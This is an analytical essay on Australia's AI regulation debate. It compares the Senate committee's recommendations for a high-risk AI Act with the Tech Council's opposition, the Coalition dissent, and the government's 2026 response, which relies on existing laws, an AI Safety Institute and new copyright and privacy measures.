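The committee rejected the technology industry's main argument about AI law, but the government later accepted most of it. The senators tabled their final report on 26 November 2024, according to *Increased AI regulation?*, a summary by the law firm MinterEllison. They recommended a new economy-wide law on high-risk AI, which the Tech Council had opposed the month before. In its response, tabled on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) said existing laws would remain the foundation of its approach, and it did not promise an AI Act.

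### The Tech Council's answer to the proposals paper

The government published its three options and the text of its guardrails on 5 September 2024. The Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*, a briefing for members from the same week, lists ten proposed duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Developers and deployers would have to assign responsibility for compliance, manage risks, control the quality and origin of their data, test and monitor their systems, and make sure a person could intervene. They would also have to tell people when they were dealing with AI, let those affected challenge the outcome, share information along the supply chain, keep records, and certify that they had complied.

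The first nine duties also appear in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, where the tenth is to engage with the people affected instead of to obtain certification. A company that followed the standard would already have done most of the work the binding version required.

The Tech Council supported both documents, and Jones quoted Kassabgi calling them "a crucial step". In its briefing, the Tech Council favoured options that drew on "the expertise of well-established regulators", which fits Option 1 or Option 2. It also had questions about where the threshold for high risk would be, whether companies would assess themselves, and how enforcement would work.

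The Tech Council's October submission was firmer. Swan (2024) reports in *Time-Consuming and Costly* that the council did not support a new overarching AI Act or a single AI regulator. It repeated its argument from Pounder's time that a single regulator would leave expertise in silos, and added that setting one up would be slow and costly.

Atlassian and the four big banks also opposed a standalone Act, Swan reported. The Financial Services Council (FSC) supported Option 2, but the journalists' and performers' union wanted an AI Act for the whole economy. The consumer body ACCAN also wanted one in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), as a "default baseline" to which the government could add rules for particular fields. The consultation drew over 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published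 responses*. Husic said they showed overwhelming support for action on high-risk AI but disagreement about its form.

### Where the committee and the industry agreed

The committee made 13 recommendations, and the first ten bear most directly on the industry's position. The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, replied to each one in their *Dissenting report*.

| Committee's recommendation | Industry position | McGrath and Reynolds |
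|---|---|---|
| 1. Pass a new law on high-risk AI for the whole economy | Tech Council opposed it | Only as a last resort, to fill gaps |
| 2. Define high risk by principles, with an open-ended list of examples | Tech Council supported this approach | List redundant if the principles are good enough |
| 3. Put general-purpose models on the list | Some large developers opposed it | List redundant |
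| 4. Increase support for Australian AI capability | Tech Council had asked for investment | Agreed that capability was important |
| 5. Treat AI that affects rights at work as high-risk | The Australian Information Industry Association had named recruitment as a high-risk use | Opposed |
| 6–7. Apply work health and safety law to AI, and consult workers and employers on further rules | Two Australian technology executives had backed the use of safety law | Supported, with limits |
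| 8–10. Make developers disclose and pay for copyrighted training material, and consult creators on payment for AI outputs | Tech Council had warned in 2023 against tighter copyright | Opposed breaches of copyright and supported the consultation on payment |

To define high risk, the committee combined principles with a list so that each would offset the other's weaknesses. It named the Tech Council and the Law Council among the supporters of this approach.

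The Tech Council and the committee agreed on how to define high-risk AI, but the committee recommended putting that definition into an Act the Tech Council didn't want. The same definition would work under any of the three options.

The examples in the list would help companies predict how a regulator or court would apply the principles. McGrath and Reynolds overlooked this purpose when they argued that good principles would already cover every high-risk use, though they may be right about that.

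### The case for an AI Act

In its chapter on regulation, the committee (Parliament of Australia) started from the risk-based approach that the Tech Council also supported. It then gave two main reasons for rejecting Option 1, which was to adapt existing laws.

The first reason was that the "breadth and scale" of the threats called for a comprehensive response. This is a weak argument against Option 1, because all three options could impose the same guardrails. Serious threats justify strict duties, but Parliament could write them into existing laws.

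The committee's second and better reason was that it expected Option 1 to produce "siloed, inconsistent regulation" and make existing gaps worse. The government's paper had already described some of these gaps. Many laws assume that a human makes the decisions, and people harmed by AI may be unable to get redress if they can't find out how the system works. Gaps in knowledge about how models are trained also make it hard to know what rules the models need. Parliament could fix the assumption about human decisions by amending the relevant laws. Training is harder to cover that way, because general-purpose models are used across industries.

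The committee feared silos in which each field had its own rules, while the Tech Council feared that a new regulator would keep the expertise to itself. Parliament could avoid both problems by passing one set of duties and leaving existing regulators to enforce them in their own fields. The committee made 13 recommendations but did not propose a single regulator of the AI industry, the part of the scheme that the Tech Council had criticised most specifically. It also did not say who would enforce the Act.

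The committee said less about why it preferred Option 3 to Option 2. It saw merit in both and accepted that Parliament would have to amend some laws anyway, including those on workplace safety and elections. It preferred a standalone Act because piecemeal reform might leave some rights unprotected and would require Parliament to keep updating many separate laws. These are mainly objections to Option 1, since under Option 2 Parliament could make many of the updates in the framework law. The committee did not explain why that would be inadequate.

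The committee admitted that an AI Act could duplicate existing rules, and said the government should try to minimise this. A bank that used AI to assess loans, for example, might have to satisfy both the new Act and its existing financial regulators. The committee thought that better coordination, efficiency and consistency with other countries outweighed the duplication, but it did not estimate the costs on either side.

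The foreign comparison was also weaker than the committee suggested. The committee said an Australian Act would match the current or intended approaches of the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. But it also reported that the British government had only announced that it would introduce an AI bill, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order relied less on enforcement than the European law did.

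The committee also understated support for starting with existing law. It attributed this view "particularly" to the big technology companies that develop general-purpose models, but its chapter quotes the broadcaster SBS, the Financial Services Council and the Governance Institute of Australia making similar arguments. Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay also wanted the government to adapt existing laws where appropriate, then write specific rules for any gaps. The Productivity Commission's submission on the proposals paper favoured existing regulation and regulators "wherever possible". This doesn't make the committee's conclusion wrong, but support for the Tech Council's approach went well beyond companies protecting their own products.

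### General-purpose models

Recommendation 3 would put general-purpose models on the list of high-risk uses, even though people also put them to harmless ones.

Most of the committee's reasons were about the companies. It objected to their secrecy, market power and record of avoiding regulation, their use of copyrighted and personal material without permission, and their evasive answers to the senators. These complaints are serious, but competition, copyright and privacy law would address many of them better, and a company's bad conduct does not show that its model is dangerous.

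The committee had a stronger argument earlier in the chapter, where it noted that the most capable models might help people design chemical weapons or exploit flaws in safety-critical software. Those risks come from the model's abilities, so it makes sense to put duties on the developer before anyone chooses a use. But they would justify a rule for the most capable models more easily than one for every general-purpose model.

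Some large developers said compliance would be burdensome. The committee replied that firms able to build these models could afford to comply (Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence). This argument is convincing for Amazon, Google and Meta, but less so for a start-up or research group that builds a small model.

The University of Sydney asked whether the government meant to cover every system that used a general-purpose model or only the models themselves. The university had several chatbots and agents that ran on such models, and considered them too low-risk to need legislation. The committee probably meant only the models, since it wrote mostly about developers, but its recommendation doesn't make this clear.

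### Work and copyright

The committee wanted the definition of high-risk AI to cover more workplace uses than the government had proposed. According to the committee's chapter on work (Parliament of Australia), the government's paper treated automated CV screening as potentially high-risk, but not software that fills in payroll details from attendance records. The committee objected that payroll errors could seriously harm workers. It recommended that the definition clearly include any AI that affects people's rights at work.

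Although underpaying someone can cause harm, this recommendation fits poorly with a risk-based approach. It would cover a system because of what it affects, however small or unlikely the harm, whereas the government's proposed principles would have taken the severity and extent of the harm into account.

Extending work health and safety law was consistent with the Tech Council's preference for using existing regulatory regimes. The committee saw no conflict between extending that law and introducing a new Act. It expected the Act to set common duties and other laws to deal with particular problems.

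The industry did worse on copyright. AI developers and some production companies had asked for an exemption to train models on copyrighted work. The committee wanted developers to disclose what they used, obtain licences and pay. It called the companies' conduct "theft", though it said that if the practice was not already unlawful, it should be. It was especially critical of Google, which had declined to reveal its training data, partly to protect its own intellectual property.

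This was only partly the tightening the Tech Council had warned against in 2023, because much of what the committee proposed was compliance with existing rules on permission and payment. The duty to disclose training material would be a new burden, but without it copyright holders would struggle to find out whether a developer had used their work.

### The dissent and the additional comments

McGrath and Reynolds were closer to the Tech Council's position on the form of the law. They did not necessarily oppose an AI Act, but wanted Parliament to amend existing laws first. They said an Act would "invariably" harm private-sector productivity, but gave no estimate of the harm.

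The two senators cited Worrall's forecast of up to $115 billion a year when they opposed Recommendation 5. The Tech Council's matching estimate did not account for regulation, so it isn't evidence that workplace rules would reduce the benefits. The recommendation only covers AI that affects workers' rights, but the senators argued as though the committee wanted to classify every use of AI at work as high-risk.

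They supported applying health and safety law to genuine risks, but did not accept one union body's description of keystroke and email monitoring as "dehumanising". They also opposed requiring businesses that followed the relevant laws to consult employees about their use of AI. Their disagreement with the unions is smaller than it seems, because health and safety law already requires consultation on the risks it covers.

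The dissenters accused the government of doing "absolutely nothing" in the ten months since it had admitted that existing laws were inadequate. This was unfair, because the government had published the voluntary standard and the proposals paper in September. Their criticism of the delay was also hard to reconcile with their view that an AI Act should be a last resort, though they could consistently have supported faster amendments to other laws.

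The Australian Greens thought the committee had paid too little attention to mainstream uses of AI, which they considered often beneficial but always risky to some degree. They asked for consultation on a national AI strategy and for guidance to stop companies using old contracts to claim performers' voices or likenesses for AI. They also wanted the government to fully automate decisions only where this would leave the people affected better off.

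Independent senator David Pocock was mainly concerned about speed. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), he supported all of the chair's recommendations and asked for a bill on guardrails in the next sitting period. He also wanted a bill to strengthen copyright law and money in the next federal budget for a national AI safety centre.

### What the government decided

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, a little over a year after the committee reported. The plan's three goals are to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Under the first two, the government promised support for training, data centres, local AI companies and small businesses adopting AI. The Tech Council had requested broadly this kind of national plan and investment, though the Greens had also asked for a strategy.

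The formal reply to the committee took about four months longer. The Australian Government (2026) arranged it under seven themes rather than accepting or rejecting each recommendation. It dealt with the proposed AI Act, the definition of high risk and general-purpose models in the same part as workplace safety and several other subjects. It did not explicitly reject Recommendation 1, but its statement that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks implies that it was not adopting it.

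The government listed much the same laws as the Tech Council had in 2023. It also planned some changes, including privacy reform and a "digital duty of care" that would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms.

The government did not go as far as Option 1, under which Parliament would have written the ten guardrails into existing laws. It did not commit to making them binding by any route. The Tech Council got its way on the AI Act, and the government also left out binding duties that the Tech Council had been willing to discuss.

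The government did not respond in detail to the committee's argument about gaps and inconsistency. In January 2024 it had accepted that existing law did not deal adequately with the risks of AI. By 2026 it was emphasising that Australia had "strong protections in place to address many risks", while agreeing that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. These statements are compatible, but they leave open what will happen where protections are missing.

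Part of the answer is the Australian AI Safety Institute, which has $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26. It will test the most capable models, advise ministers and regulators, and work with similar bodies overseas. Pocock had asked for a similar body. The institute "will not be a regulator", so if it finds a dangerous model, it will have to rely on others to act. Its advice could still help existing regulators judge general-purpose models.

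The government's view on jobs was close to the industry's. It cited research by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, which found that AI was more likely to assist with most work than replace it in the near term. The agency estimated that only 4% of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation, and it expected the largest effects on employment to be at least a decade away. But it based its analysis on the abilities of GPT-4, as the Tech Council's modellers had in 2023, so the 4% figure is probably too low and the largest effects will probably come sooner than it expected.

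The workplace recommendations had mixed results. The government promised to keep consulting employers and unions, in line with Recommendation 7. A review of the model health and safety laws was considering AI, but the government did not commit to changing those laws. Recommendation 5 could have little effect because the government had not adopted a legal definition of high-risk AI.

AI developers lost most clearly on copyright. The government ruled out an exception for text and data mining, which would have let them copy protected works to train models without permission. It was consulting on licensing, on the status of material made with AI, and on a cheaper way to enforce small claims. Cheaper enforcement would help artists who know that a developer has used their work, but the government did not commit to the disclosure duty that would help other artists find out whether theirs had been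 used.

A new Privacy Act duty that takes effect on 10 December 2026 shows how the government's preferred approach can work. Organisations covered by the Act will have to explain in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions they largely automate and what personal information they use to make them. The duty applies to decisions that affect people's rights or interests, whether or not the software uses AI. For example, an insurer that uses software to decide claims might have to disclose this and list the kinds of customer information the software uses.

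The duty does not entitle a customer to an explanation of a particular decision. The committee had recommended a right to request one, and the government was still considering it as part of its work on automated decisions in public services. Until that right exists, people will have to look in privacy policies, which few are likely to read. The committee cited a study that found the average Australian would need 46 hours a month to read all the policies they encountered.
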